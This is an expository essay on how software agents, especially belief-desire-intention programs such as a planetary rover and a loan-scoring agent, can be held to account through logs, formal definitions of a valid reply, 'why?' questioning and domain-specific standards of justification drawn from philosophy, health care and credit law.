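# Explaining a software agent's behaviour through a series of questions and answers

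## What it means to call a software agent to account

A software agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals, often without a person approving each step. Calling it to account means requiring it to explain and justify what it did to someone who has the right to ask. Computer scientists who study multi-agent systems (groups of programs that interact with one another and with people) took much of this idea from research on public administration, where a minister, civil servant or agency has to answer. They also took from it the idea, important here, that the person who gets an answer may ask another question.

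### A rover that stopped

Consider a planetary rover with an instruction to take a sample. It drives from its starting position to a waypoint and stops there. Its operator expected it to drive on to the sampling site and drill. The operator believes the terrain was safe, while the rover, at the waypoint, had perceived that it no longer was. Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, use this case to illustrate a method for tracing such a mismatch through questions and answers. (A second program plays the operator in their implementation, so the case is a worked example and tells us nothing yet about how people behave.)

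*Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents* (Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, 2018) calls the rover, which must answer, the account-giver, and the operator, who is entitled to the answer, the account-taker. An account-taker can be a person or another program.

The rover is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) follows the standard reading, in which beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are its goals, and intentions are the plans it has committed to. These terms come from everyday psychology, but here they name data structures. A belief is an entry in a list of logical facts, so the rover "believes" that the terrain is safe exactly when that fact is on the list.

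What the agent can do depends on its library of plans. Each plan has a guard, meaning the beliefs that must hold before the agent may select that plan. The rover's program, which Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, print in full, has just four plans:

- If a message has arrived asking for a sample, adopt the goal of being at the sampling site.
- If the rover has that goal, is at the start and the terrain is safe, drive to the waypoint.
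- If the rover has that goal, is at the waypoint and the terrain is safe, drive to the sampling site and adopt the goal of taking a sample.
- If the rover is at the sampling site and has the goal of taking a sample, drill.

In each cycle, the program takes in new perceptions, updates the beliefs, picks a plan whose guard holds, and carries it out. Once "the terrain is safe" is no longer among the beliefs at the waypoint, the guard on the second drive fails. No other plan applies, so the program selects an empty plan and the rover stays where it is.

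A trace is the time-ordered record of the agent's perceptions, beliefs, plan choices and actions. For accountability, the trace has to cover more than what the agent did, because the operator wants to know about a drive that never happened, which would not appear in a log of completed actions.

Without the trace, the operator sees only a stationary rover, which quite a few histories could produce. The rover might have lost its goal or failed to register that it had reached the waypoint. Its library might lack the plan the operator has in mind, or rank another plan above it. *Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari, 2026) starts from the same difficulty, that observed behaviour alone can leave a BDI agent's decisions hard to interpret. Handing over the whole trace would only partly help. As Dennis and Oren point out, real BDI programs nest plans inside plans, many of them too fine-grained to mean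 much to a reader, and following them may take about as much effort as debugging any other software. Somebody has to pick out the part of the trace that bears on what puzzles the operator, and at the outset neither the operator nor the rover has the other's picture of events.

### Information, debate and judgment

Many relations between people involve explanation but not accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability narrowly enough to exclude these relations. Under this definition, an actor (the account-giver) must explain and justify its conduct to a forum (the account-taker), the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had European public bodies in mind, and the forums in the article include parliaments, courts and auditors.

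The definition has wide support, at least among scholars who define the term. Schillemans (2013), in *The Public Accountability Review*, reviewed 210 articles with "accountability" in the title or keywords, from 40 journals in six disciplines. Only 53% gave a formal definition. About three quarters of those definitions fell within what Schillemans calls a minimal consensus: accountability is about providing answers to others with a legitimate claim, is a relation between parties, looks back at past conduct, and unfolds in phases. Schillemans takes the phases from Bovens and from the political scientist Richard Mulgan, so the two accounts are not independent, but the count of definitions is evidence that the core idea is widely shared.

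Calling an agent to account has three phases. In the information phase, the account-giver reports on its conduct. In the debating phase, the account-taker assesses the report and may ask for more, and the account-giver answers questions and defends its conduct where necessary. In the judgment phase, the account-taker reaches a conclusion and decides whether to use any available sanctions. For the rover, the information phase might consist of the status message "stopped at waypoint, terrain unsafe". The debate begins when the operator replies that the terrain looked fine and asks what changed. In the judgment phase, the operator decides whether stopping was right and what should happen to the rover's program.

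Questioning therefore belongs to the debating phase, but the definitions do not require a long exchange. Bovens requires that the forum be able to interrogate the actor, and a later restatement, *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, says that a debate "may ensue". An operator who reads the status message, finds it adequate and closes the matter has still held the rover to account, provided that the operator could have asked more. If a series of questions is generally necessary, it must be for another reason, such as the difficulty of giving a good enough answer in one go.

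The possibility of consequences is the most disputed part of the definition. Some scholars would count reporting, justifying and debating as enough. Bovens disagrees, arguing that the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from a "non-committal provision of information". He still prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because an ombudsman with no power to punish may secure redress, and because many forums reward good conduct. The wider word suits software well, because fining a rover would achieve nothing, whereas an operator can rewrite its plans, narrow its tasks or take it out of service.

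Accountability depends on the account-taker asking questions, so an agent that can answer them is useful only if its operator asks. Schillemans mentions three doctoral projects at Utrecht, one of them Schillemans's own, that set out to explain accountability deficits. They independently found that the fault lay with the forum (the account-taker), which made little use of the mechanisms it had and did not care very much about the delegated task.

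### Neighbouring ideas

Transparency is the idea people most often confuse with accountability. In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007), Jonathan Fox questions the common assumption that transparency produces accountability. Publicity works through shame, so it may not affect people who feel none. Fox distinguishes "opaque" from "clear" transparency and "soft" from "hard" accountability. As Cranefield and colleagues summarise the argument, opaque transparency only gives people access to information, which need not lead to any accountability. Transparency and accountability overlap only where someone has the capacity or the right to demand answers. That alone is soft accountability, and hard accountability adds consequences. A rover that uploads its full trace to a public server every night is transparent in the opaque sense. It is also accountable in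 the soft sense if its operator has the right to ask "why did you stop?" and get a reply.

This obligation to reply is called answerability. Cranefield and colleagues treat it as the part of accountability that consists in having to answer questions within an agreed scope, and they formally define it as a conditional obligation with a deadline. They note that it resembles explainability, the capacity of a system to make its decisions intelligible. An explainable system can give explanations to anyone who wants them, but an answerable system owes its answers to a specific party, whether or not answering is convenient.

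Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, in *Is Explanation the Real Key Factor for Innovation?* (2020), give an example of an explanation that is correct but not enough on its own. Two programs run a cash machine. One deals with the customer, and the other, a parser, converts the typed amount into a number. A customer types "one hundred" in words, and the parser fails. When asked why, the parser can report that it found a letter where the first digit should be. That doesn't get the machine working again, because the parser has no information about where the text came from or what the number was for. The program that deals with the customer has that information, so it can use the parser's report to work out that the customer made a mistake and ask for the amount again.

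Baldoni and colleagues conclude that such systems lack channels that carry accounts to the party able to act on them. They therefore give accountability two dimensions. The normative dimension covers who may legitimately ask and who must be ready to answer. The structural dimension requires the account-giver to control the process in question and be aware of the situation it will account for. The rover meets the structural requirement for its decision to stop, but would not meet it if the operator asked why mission planners had chosen that waypoint.

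Responsibility is a looser concept than accountability. Cranefield and colleagues borrow an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which two people meet and marry because a third person did not take the empty seat between them on a bus. The third person is in a sense responsible for the marriage, but nobody would ask them to account for it. In computer science, research on responsibility has mostly concerned how to assign blame when a group plan fails. Cranefield and colleagues set that work aside because the account-taker assigns blame, and they are interested in what the account-giver must be able to do. The terms are still easy to confuse. In their abstract, they say they formalise responsibility, but in the paper they formalise answerability.

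Control is broader than accountability. An operator who overrides the rover by remote command directs its behaviour without hearing any account of it, so Bovens would class the command as control but not accountability.

### The claim, and what it asks of an agent

Cranefield and colleagues formally define when a reply to a question counts as valid, but they concede that their definition does not fully specify which reasons the reply should contain. They believe that the right reasons will be "domain- and context-dependent", and that the two agents will generally need a dialogue "to build up mutual information through a series of queries". By "mutual information" they mean information that both agents come to share, not the quantity of that name in Claude Shannon's theory of communication.

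The claim has two parts, that the adequacy of an account depends on context and that reaching an adequate one takes several rounds of questioning, and either could be true without the other. Reasons that satisfy a rover operator might not satisfy an accident investigator, yet a well-designed single report might serve both. It is also possible that one fixed standard applies everywhere but still takes several rounds to meet. Cranefield and colleagues offer no evidence for either part, and present both as expectations at the end of a definition they call preliminary.

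Elsewhere in the same paper they give a different reason for dialogue. "Full accountability cannot be achieved by one-off queries alone," they write, because accountability should lead to improvement in the system, and improvement requires that the parties be able to challenge and defend what the agent did. This argument would stand even if every first answer were complete. It appears in a list of properties that an accountable agent should have:

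- Expectation-aware: the agent can tell when other parties' expectations apply to it, including the duty to answer questions, and its reasoning allows for the prospect of being held to account after a failure.
- Answerable: the agent can answer questions about its past decisions within a scope settled beforehand. Questions may come late, so it has to keep enough of a record.
- Argumentative: the agent can take part in extended dialogues in which the parties challenge, justify and further query beliefs, plans, norms and values.
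- Meta-cognitive: the agent can change its own plans, its way of selecting them, its handling of failures, its norms or its values as a result of such a dialogue.
- Value-aware, which applies only where the agent's actions affect people: the agent keeps track of how much different human values matter to those it serves, and takes this into account in its reasoning.

Dennis and Oren's rover meets some of the conditions on this list. It can use its trace to answer questions, and it can dispute a claim about what it believed. But its program doesn't represent a duty to answer, and its plan library is fixed, so a conversation with the operator couldn't change what it does at the next waypoint.

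The emphasis on improvement reflects a choice about what accountability is for. Cranefield and colleagues start from three purposes that Bovens found in writing about government: democratic control, preventing concentrations of power, and learning. They keep control and learning as the most relevant to software and drop the concern with power, "assuming that our agents are not power-seeking", a large assumption that they make in a parenthesis. The case for learning also has weaker support than their survey suggests. In an article with Bovens and others, Schillemans described learning as one of three main debates in the accountability literature, but withdrew the statement after a systematic count found very few papers about it. This suggests that few people who study accountability in human institutions have looked at whether it produces learning, not that it fails to do so.

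### Three things a series of questions might achieve

Suppose the operator questions the rover for as long as necessary. One possible result is that the operator understands why the rover stopped. This requires a faithful explanation, one that reports what produced the behaviour. If the rover wrongly gave a low battery as the reason, the operator might be satisfied but mistaken. Whether the operator can now predict what the rover will do at the next doubtful patch of ground is a better test of understanding than whether the operator feels well informed.

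Another possible result is that the two parties find where they disagree, which is what Dennis and Oren designed their method to do. In the rover's case, the parties differ over a single belief about the terrain. Finding the difference does not settle it, because the rover's chain of reasons ends at a perception that came from outside the program. Further questions to the rover cannot establish whether the ground was unsafe or a sensor was faulty. Dennis and Oren also leave open how either party should revise its beliefs afterwards.

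The operator may also become able to judge the rover's conduct and correct it. Only this result completes the relation that Bovens describes, and it depends on things that a conversation does not provide, including the authority to change the rover's program and some evidence about the terrain besides the rover's own. Without such authority, an operator may understand the causes of five needless stops perfectly and still be unable to do anything about a sixth. Nor is understanding strictly required, since an operator who has seen the five stops can take the rover out of service without knowing what caused them.

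## A formal definition of an adequate answer

An operator with the right to question the rover also needs a way to tell whether its answer is good enough. Cranefield and colleagues first define the obligation to answer, leaving "valid reply" undefined but requiring the two parties to understand it in the same way. They then propose one possible definition.

### The obligation to reply

They write the obligation in notation borrowed from an existing logic of deadlines:

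$$\text{answerable}(ag, at, QL, S, \delta t, rt) \equiv \forall q\,\big[\text{PREV}(\text{ask}(at, ag, q)) \wedge \text{in\_scope}(q, QL, S) \rightarrow O(\text{valid\_reply}(ag, at, q, S, \delta t) < now + rt)\big]$$

In words, whenever the account-taker has just asked a question that is within scope, the account-giver must send a valid reply before the deadline. The symbols mean the following:

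- $ag$ and $at$ are the account-giver and the account-taker, here the rover and its operator.
- $QL$ is the query language, which determines what questions the operator can express at all. The rover's might allow questions about which plans it selected and which conditions it checked.
- $S$ is the scope, which narrows the expressible questions to those the operator is entitled to ask. It might cover the sampling task and exclude everything else the rover does.
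- $\delta t$ is how far back questions may reach. It can be infinite.
- $rt$ is the longest time the rover may take to reply.
- $q$ is the question, and $\text{PREV}(\text{ask}(at, ag, q))$ holds when asking it was the action that led to the current state.
- $O(a < t)$ is an obligation to do $a$ before time $t$. The variable $now$ is the moment when the conditions became true, so the clock starts when the operator asks.

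The parties may agree on the language and scope, or someone may impose them. The formula does not refer to earlier questions, so ten questions create ten separate obligations, each with its own deadline. It also specifies no consequence for missing a deadline.

### Two kinds of valid reply

Whether a reply is valid depends on the trace, which must include the agent's successes, its failed plans and actions, and the options it considered but did not select. Cranefield and colleagues treat the trace as a set of facts and keep only those from the last $\delta t$ units of time that are relevant to the question and scope. The resulting set is $\tau$. They leave open whether relevance can be defined in this way. If it cannot, $\tau$ contains the whole trace for that period.

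A question is a statement with blanks in it, such as "at the waypoint, the rover selected plan $P$". A substitution $\sigma$ fills in the blanks, and $\sigma(q)$ is the completed statement. The first clause covers questions that have no answer:

$$\text{if there is no } \sigma \text{ such that } \tau \models \sigma(q), \text{ then } \text{reply}(ag, at, q, \bot) \text{ is valid}$$

The symbol $\models$ means "entails", and $\bot$ is a report of failure. The rover may reply that it has no answer if the trace entails no way of filling in the blanks. $\tau$ comes from the full trace of the rover's reasoning, whether or not the rover stored it. A rover that deleted its records therefore cannot validly report failure if the full trace would have supplied an answer, although an operator without access to that trace would have trouble detecting the invalid report.

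The second clause covers everything else:

$$\text{if } \tau \models \sigma(q),\ \ \tau = reasons \mathbin{\dot\cup} rest\ \text{ and }\ rest \not\models \sigma(q), \text{ then } \text{reply}(ag, at, q, \langle\sigma, reasons\rangle) \text{ is valid}$$

The answer must follow from the trace. The rover splits the trace into two parts that don't overlap: the reasons it sends and the rest. The answer must not follow from the rest alone, so it depends on the stated reasons.

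### Testing the rover's replies

Cranefield and colleagues give no worked example, but the rover can supply one. Suppose the operator asks which plan the rover selected at the waypoint. The answer is the empty plan, which leaves it standing still. Suppose also that the trace for that cycle holds six facts:

1. No new request for a sample has arrived.
2. The rover is not at its starting position.
3. The rover does not believe that the terrain is safe.
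4. The rover is not at the sampling site.
5. The rover does not have the goal of taking a sample.
6. The battery is at 80%.

In this example, the program's rules are background knowledge and not part of the trace. They are the four plans with their conditions, plus the rule that the program selects the empty plan when no other plan applies. The answer therefore follows only if the facts rule out all four plans. Fact 1 rules out the plan that responds to a request. Either fact 2 or fact 3 rules out the first drive, but only fact 3 rules out the second. Either fact 4 or fact 5 rules out drilling. So facts 1, 3 and 4 are enough for the answer, and so are facts 1, 3 and 5.

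The table shows which replies pass the second clause. The last column is for a log with a seventh entry, which records that the rover selected the empty plan.

| Reasons the rover sends | Log omits the plan choice | Log includes the plan choice |
|---|---|---|
| The whole log | Valid | Valid |
| Terrain not believed safe (3) | Valid | Not valid |
| No new request (1) | Valid | Not valid |
| Not at the sampling site (4) | Not valid | Not valid |
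| Not at the site, and no goal of taking a sample (4 and 5) | Valid | Not valid |
| Battery at 80% (6) | Not valid | Not valid |
| Terrain not believed safe, plus the recorded plan choice | Does not arise | Valid |

The definition sets no upper limit on reasons, so a rover can meet its obligation by overwhelming the operator with data. Even sending the whole log is valid, because no entries are left out from which the answer could follow. The rover can also include unnecessary reasons, such as the state of its battery, as long as it includes something necessary too.

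The clause requires only that removing the reasons breaks the inference, even if the reasons aren't enough to support the answer by themselves. Facts 1 and 3 are both needed for the answer, so the rover may send either one alone. "I stopped because no new request had arrived" is a valid reply, although it doesn't establish that the rover would stop, since no new request arrives on most of its other drives either.

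The definition is stricter than ordinary conversation when either of two causes would be enough. Suppose the operator asks only whether the conditions ruled out drilling. The rover was away from the sampling site and had no goal of taking a sample, and either fact was enough to rule it out. The rover has to mention both, because if it mentions only its location, the answer still follows from the missing goal. More generally, when several sets of facts would each support an answer, valid reasons must include at least one fact from every set.

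All of this depends on whether the trace records the conclusion itself. If the log includes the plan choice, that entry supports the answer by itself, so every valid reply must include it. "I did not believe the terrain was safe", the reply the operator most wants, is then no longer valid alone. The plan choice isn't valid alone either, because the other facts still entail it. If the background knowledge contained no rules linking conditions to plan choices, the plan choice alone would be valid, and the rover could reply that it selected the empty plan because it selected the empty plan. Cranefield and colleagues don't discuss this point. Their full trace records plan executions, so the last column is probably the literal reading of their definition. A designer could get the results in the middle column by excluding any entry that merely restates the answer before applying the test.

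The example also assumes that the log has an explicit entry for each condition that failed. Many agent languages treat a missing belief as false. If the log represented unsafe terrain only by the absence of "the terrain is safe", the empty plan would follow even from an empty log. No set of reasons could then pass the second clause, and the first clause would not apply either, so the question would have a true answer but no valid reply. This is a good reason for the trace to record failed checks, as it does in the paper.

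### What the definition leaves open

Six facts give 64 possible selections, including the empty one. When the log omits the plan choice, 52 of these selections are valid reasons for the rover's answer.

One could tighten the definition by requiring the reasons to be sufficient and to include no fact that could be removed. That would leave two selections: facts 1, 3 and 4, or facts 1, 3 and 5. Both still include fact 1, that no request had arrived, which seems irrelevant, and neither singles out the terrain, fact 3. The operator cares about the terrain because they expected the rover to drive to the sampling site, and only fact 3 prevented that. This expectation isn't in the rover's log. An engineer investigating a lost radio message would have a different expectation and would want fact 1.

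So the example supports Cranefield and colleagues' view that the right reasons depend on domain and context, at least in the sense that logical tests on the trace won't identify them. Courts and professions have their own standards for what counts as sufficient. Cranefield and colleagues bring in dialogue at this point.

That argument supports dialogue but does not prove that it is necessary. A valid reply may well leave the operator puzzled, but more questions are only one remedy. The operator could include the expectation in the opening question by asking why the rover stopped instead of driving on. A designer who knew the operators well could build in a rule for choosing reasons. A proof would require a model of what the account-taker already knows, a test for when they have learned enough, and a demonstration that no single reply passes the test. The definition contains neither the model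 nor the test. Its two clauses mention the account-taker only as the addressee, so a reply that is valid for one account-taker is valid for all of them. Dennis and Oren's later method partly fills this gap by representing the views of both participants.

### Deciding what to record

An agent that logged its full trace could answer anything in scope, but it would have to store a great deal. Cranefield and colleagues therefore ask when a smaller log will do. They describe the reduction as a projection $f_S$, a rule for what to keep given the scope $S$, and require that

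$$\tau\!\upharpoonright_{q,S}\ \models \sigma(q) \iff \tau^{f_S}\!\upharpoonright_{q}\ \models \sigma(q)$$

for every question in scope, every possible trace and every substitution. (The hook marks the restriction to relevant facts.) The reduced log must give exactly the answers that the full trace would have given. It must do so for every possible trace because the designer chooses the rule before the rover sets out.

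A log can satisfy this condition and still lack the facts needed for a valid reason. Suppose that the only questions in scope have the form "which plan did you select in cycle $n$?" A log that lists only plan choices satisfies the condition. But the rover can then offer only the plan choice as a reason, and that isn't valid by itself, because the other facts in the full trace still entail the answer. The rover would have the right answer but be unable to give a valid reply. One way to prevent this is to include follow-up questions about conditions in the scope as well, such as "which conditions for the second drive failed in cycle $n$?"

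The rover need not answer a follow-up that falls outside the scope, and it may be unable to. Suppose the log keeps plans and conditions but not camera images. The operator learns that the rover did not believe the terrain was safe, and asks what it saw. The parties can widen the scope for the next mission, but they can't recover the images from this one. The time limit can also put a follow-up out of scope. If $\delta t$ is one day, counted back from each question, then a question 23 hours after the stop is in time, but a follow-up two hours later is not.

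This makes the reduced log poorly suited to dialogue. Dialogue is attractive because it is hard to know in advance which reasons someone will need, but a designer can save storage only by deciding in advance which reasons nobody will need. The authors list the choice of projection as an open problem, along with the inverse problem of working out which questions an agent can answer from the audit trail it already keeps. The inverse problem may be more pressing when an agent's existing log was designed for another purpose.

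### Debugging with "why?" questions

Cranefield and colleagues turn to debugging for a working method of computing answers from a trace. *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions* (Winikoff, 2017) adapts to BDI programs an idea by Ko and Myers, whose Whyline software lets a programmer point to an event in a program's run and ask why it happened, or why something else did not. Whyline reduced debugging time by a factor of eight for programmers using the language Alice. In Java, novices with Whyline were about twice as fast as more experienced programmers without it. These results are for ordinary programs, and Winikoff had not yet tested the BDI version on users.

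The method defines a reason differently, as an earlier point where the agent had a choice and a different choice would have prevented the action. Most actions have many such points. The software reports the closest one, and the programmer can ask "why?" again about any part of the answer, until the chain reaches the goal that the programmer originally gave the agent. When the programmer asks why the agent took a step, the answer lists the goal that triggered the plan, the guard that held, the reasons earlier plans in the library were unavailable or had failed, and the reasons the preceding steps succeeded. This answer is fuller than the 2018 definition requires, because that definition would accept any one of several jointly necessary conditions.

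Winikoff illustrates the method with a simulated agent that has to deliver coloured blocks in a set order. While carrying one blue block, it tries to pick up another and fails. An imagined programmer asks four questions, and the software generates the answers:

1. Why did you try to pick up that block? Because the agent had the goal of delivering blocks and the guard held: the block was blue, blue was the next colour, and the agent was not holding that block.
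2. Why didn't you go to the drop zone instead? It did, but later.
3. Why did you believe that the guard held? Because the agent had put down its previous block, at a time when it already believed that the second block was blue and that it was not holding it.
4. Why did you believe that you were not holding that block? That had been true since the start.

The fourth answer seems odd to the programmer and reveals the bug. The guard checks whether the agent is holding that particular block, when it should check whether the agent is holding any block.

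The first answer already contained the faulty condition, so this example supports asking a series of questions less than it seems to. The later questions mostly drew the programmer's attention to one condition among several. That is useful, but it differs from building up shared information, and a more focused first answer might have had the same effect.

A complete answer to "why do you believe this?" would explain every step between when the belief became true and the moment the programmer is asking about, because a different step might have changed the belief. Winikoff deliberately omits these steps from the definition on the grounds that programmers would find them unhelpful. Here the choice of reasons depends on context, and the designer makes that choice before any conversation begins.

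Cranefield and colleagues think this formalism provides much of what answerability needs, but they see difficulties in using it for questions asked long after the event. A programmer debugging an agent can select a step in the trace and ask about it, but an account-taker, who typically asks because something went wrong, may have seen only part of the trace. They therefore suggest another type of question, "could you have performed X?", which an account-taker can ask without knowing what options the agent had.

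They also question the assumption that one can link each new belief to the action that produced it. Real actions can partly succeed, and their effects may not show immediately. An explanation may then have to rely on the most likely cause of an observation, which is weaker evidence than a log entry.

### What recent work would have agents log

Davies and Esfandiari's recent work on BDI agents is more specific about the minimum. It requires a log of every belief and goal the agent adds or removes, every plan it selects and every action it executes. The log must also record each plan's trigger, guard and body when the agent loads the plan, so that a later reader knows what the alternatives were.

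They identify two kinds of question that such a log may not be enough to answer. The first concerns beliefs derived from rules, which some agent languages allow. If the rover inferred that terrain was safe from its slope and surface, the log might show the slope changing but have no entry for when "safe" stopped being true. The second concerns the choice between two applicable plans. Unless the log records why the agent preferred one, for instance because it came first in the library, the explanation can't account for the choice.

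In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues add time stamps to beliefs, steps and individual runs of plans, so that an agent that repeats an action can explain the right occasion. Another agent can send an "AskWhy" message naming a step, a time and, optionally, an alternative. If the step did not happen at that time, the reply is an empty set, much like the report of failure in the 2018 definition. If the log lacks information about an action's preconditions, the reply omits those reasons, so it is less detailed but, they argue, never wrong.

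The replies can be long. When asked why it picked up a piece of garbage, a cleaning robot in the researchers' case study gave at least eight factors, five of them goals. The researchers had translated the robot's run into the explainer's format by hand. The rule for handling an AskWhy message lets the robot explain itself, but it sets no scope or deadline and doesn't check who is asking, so the robot isn't answerable to anyone in particular.

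Different readers may also need different accounts of the same log. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) describes accounts at three levels: the programming language for developers, beliefs and goals for designers, and the concepts of the application for end users. The prototype covers the first two. The paper leaves the third, which a rover operator with no interest in BDI programming would need, for future work.

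For AI agents more broadly, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, along with "reasoning traces" that include rejected plans. This closely matches the 2018 requirement to record options considered and not selected. A BDI program can log rejected plans as it runs, because it checks its plans against explicit conditions, but a language model has no equivalent list to copy into a log.

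Some of the information an investigator needs lies outside the events of the agent's run. Besides activity logs, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) calls for system documentation, change logs, and details of the tools the agent used, including their versions and known limitations. Some of this material is sensitive, so developers might keep it and release it to investigators on request.

Even a complete technical record may not answer a question about justification. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Monitoring or traces were clearly visible in 37, but only one clearly described a way for people to challenge an action and obtain a review. (A single coder did the main coding, the sample was not representative, and the systems may have controls that their documents don't mention.) They point out that a tool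 history may show an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient or which policy permitted it. Under the 2018 definition, the question "who allowed you to do that?" could be in scope and still have no answer in the log.

Shi and DiFranzo don't recommend keeping everything, because detailed logs expose private data and can become a means of surveillance. They propose giving each audience a limited view of a common record. Every view uses the same identifier for the action, so that later explanations refer to the same event. These views resemble Cranefield and colleagues' projections, but they restrict what each person sees, not necessarily what the agent stores. If the common record is kept, an authorised person can widen a view when a follow-up question requires it.

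## How the standard for a sufficient justification varies by domain

If Cranefield and colleagues are right that adequate reasons depend on domain and context, institutions that routinely require reasons should differ in which reasons they require. A refused loan is a better test of this than the rover, because several bodies of law already govern loan refusals.

Suppose a bank's software agent turns down Maria's application for an €8,000 loan. The agent awards points for four facts and approves anyone who reaches 200 points.

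| Factor | Maria's details | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Income | €2,400 a month | 80 |
| Payment history | One late payment | 45 |
| Existing debt | €6,000 | 35 |
| Time at current address | Eight months | 20 |
| Total | | 180 |

An applicant with debts under €4,000 gets 60 points for debt. That would have raised Maria's total to 205, and she would have received the loan.

### Why standards might differ

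In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin describes the parts of an argument as replies to a challenger. The speaker answers "What have you got to go on?" with data, and "How do you get there?" with a warrant, a general rule that permits the step from data to conclusion. A challenger who doubts the warrant can ask for its backing. In Maria's case, the data are the four facts in the table, and the warrant is the rule that the agent refuses anyone below 200. The backing might be the bank's records of how often people with low scores failed to repay.

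Toulmin argues that backing differs from field to field. In his examples, a system of classification backs the warrant that whales are mammals, statutes back the warrant that people born in Bermuda are British subjects, and population figures back the warrant that Saudi Arabians are Muslims. A survey could not establish the warrant about nationality. Similarly, repayment records might satisfy a credit analyst but not a discrimination lawyer, because a factor can predict default well and still be unlawful.

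I think Toulmin's scheme only weakly supports the dialogue half of the claim. Although the scheme comes with a series of questions, the bank could put data, warrant and backing in one letter. The scheme does show that somebody has to decide where the letter stops. Toulmin points out that an argument must take some warrants for granted or it will never get started, and a challenger's questions are one way to find out which warrants that challenger won't grant.

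Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) locates the variation in the question. A why-question has three parts:

$$Q = \langle P_k,\ X,\ R \rangle$$

$P_k$ is the topic, the fact that the asker wants explained. $X$ is the contrast class, a set containing the topic and its alternatives. $R$ is the relevance relation, which determines what counts as a reason. An answer has the form "$P_k$, in contrast to the rest of $X$, because $A$". It is correct only if $P_k$ is true, the other members of $X$ are false, and $A$ is true and stands in relation $R$ to the topic and contrast class.

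Van Fraassen illustrates $R$ with a father who asks his son why the porch light is on. The son replies that the switch is closed and current is reaching the bulb. Most people would find this impudent, since the father presumably wanted to hear something like "we're expecting company". If they were rewiring the house, the same reply would be a good answer.

Maria's question "why did you refuse me?" leaves open both what she is comparing the refusal with and what counts as relevant. If the alternative she has in mind is approval, her debts are a good answer. If she is comparing herself with a neighbour who got a loan, the answer is whatever differs between them, which could be that she has lived at her address for only eight months. Maria may want a reason she can do something about, while an auditor wants one that predicts default. The formal definition of a valid reply includes a topic and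 a filter for relevance, but nothing that corresponds to $X$.

Under this analysis, "domain" seems a rather coarse idea, because two people in the same field can use the same words to ask different questions. Askers usually leave $X$ and $R$ to the context, so the need for further questions depends on how well the explainer can infer that context.

### Standards that hold in every field

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon, in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987), object that van Fraassen puts no limit on the relevance relation $R$, so with a strange enough $R$, any truth explains any other. They construct a case in which the positions of the stars explain the date of John F. Kennedy's death. A bank could also declare star signs relevant to credit, and its answers would then meet the standard. Some restriction on $R$ has to come from outside the context.

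In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim listed conditions for scientific explanation, which Baldoni and colleagues summarise. The fact to be explained must follow logically from the explanation, which must contain general laws, have empirical content and be true. Other fields can easily adopt the requirement of truth but not the requirement of general laws, since no law of nature explains why the bank chose 200 as its threshold.

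Toulmin had already allowed for standards of this kind. He separates the force of a word such as "cannot", which is the same everywhere, from the criteria for using it, which vary by domain. Saying that the agent cannot approve Maria's loan rules the loan out, whether the obstacle is a statute or a shortage of funds. He also holds that an argument must be consistent before anyone can assess it.

So the standard depends only partly on context, and Cranefield and colleagues don't claim that any justification will do. But requiring truth and consistency rules out very little. For example, "Your score was below 200" is true and consistent with everything else in Maria's file, but American credit law expressly rejects it as a justification.

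### What the rules require

*What Is Accountability in Health Care?* (Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel, 1996) divides accountability into three components: who can be held to account, for what, and by what procedures. It lists at least eleven kinds of party, including patients, physicians, hospitals, insurers and employers, and six areas of conduct, including professional competence, financial performance and access to care. A surgeon's reasons for an operation could satisfy colleagues reviewing competence without addressing an employer's question about cost.

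The Emanuels also describe three models that treat questioning differently. In the professional model, physicians answer to their colleagues and to patients, with whom they share decisions. In the economic model, a dissatisfied patient goes elsewhere and need not hear any reasons. In the political model, physicians answer to a board elected by members of a community, who can speak up and vote. The Emanuels recommend different models for different relationships within the same health system. They argue for a way to organise health care and do not measure what satisfies patients, but their article does show that accountability can work with very little conversation if the account-taker is free to leave.

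Credit law in the United States is far more specific. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses credit must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. In the second case, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to reply. A statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or fell short of internal standards is not sufficient. According to the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and giving more than four is unlikely to help.

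The same commentary sets a low standard for explanation, because lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Maria's notice could read "length of residence" without adding that eight months was too short. She can ask at most one further question, to request reasons that the lender left out of the notice. The regulation gives her no right to ask why residence matters.

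European Union law is less specific about what an explanation must contain. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision about them that has legal or similarly significant effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what "meaningful" requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score that indicated very good credit and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

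A court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. The expert said it had to provide at least her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The agency would also have to supply a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

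The Court of Justice instead held that the customer has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form, so that she can express her point of view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. This conflicts with the formal definition of a valid reply, under which an agent can always meet its duty by sending the whole log.

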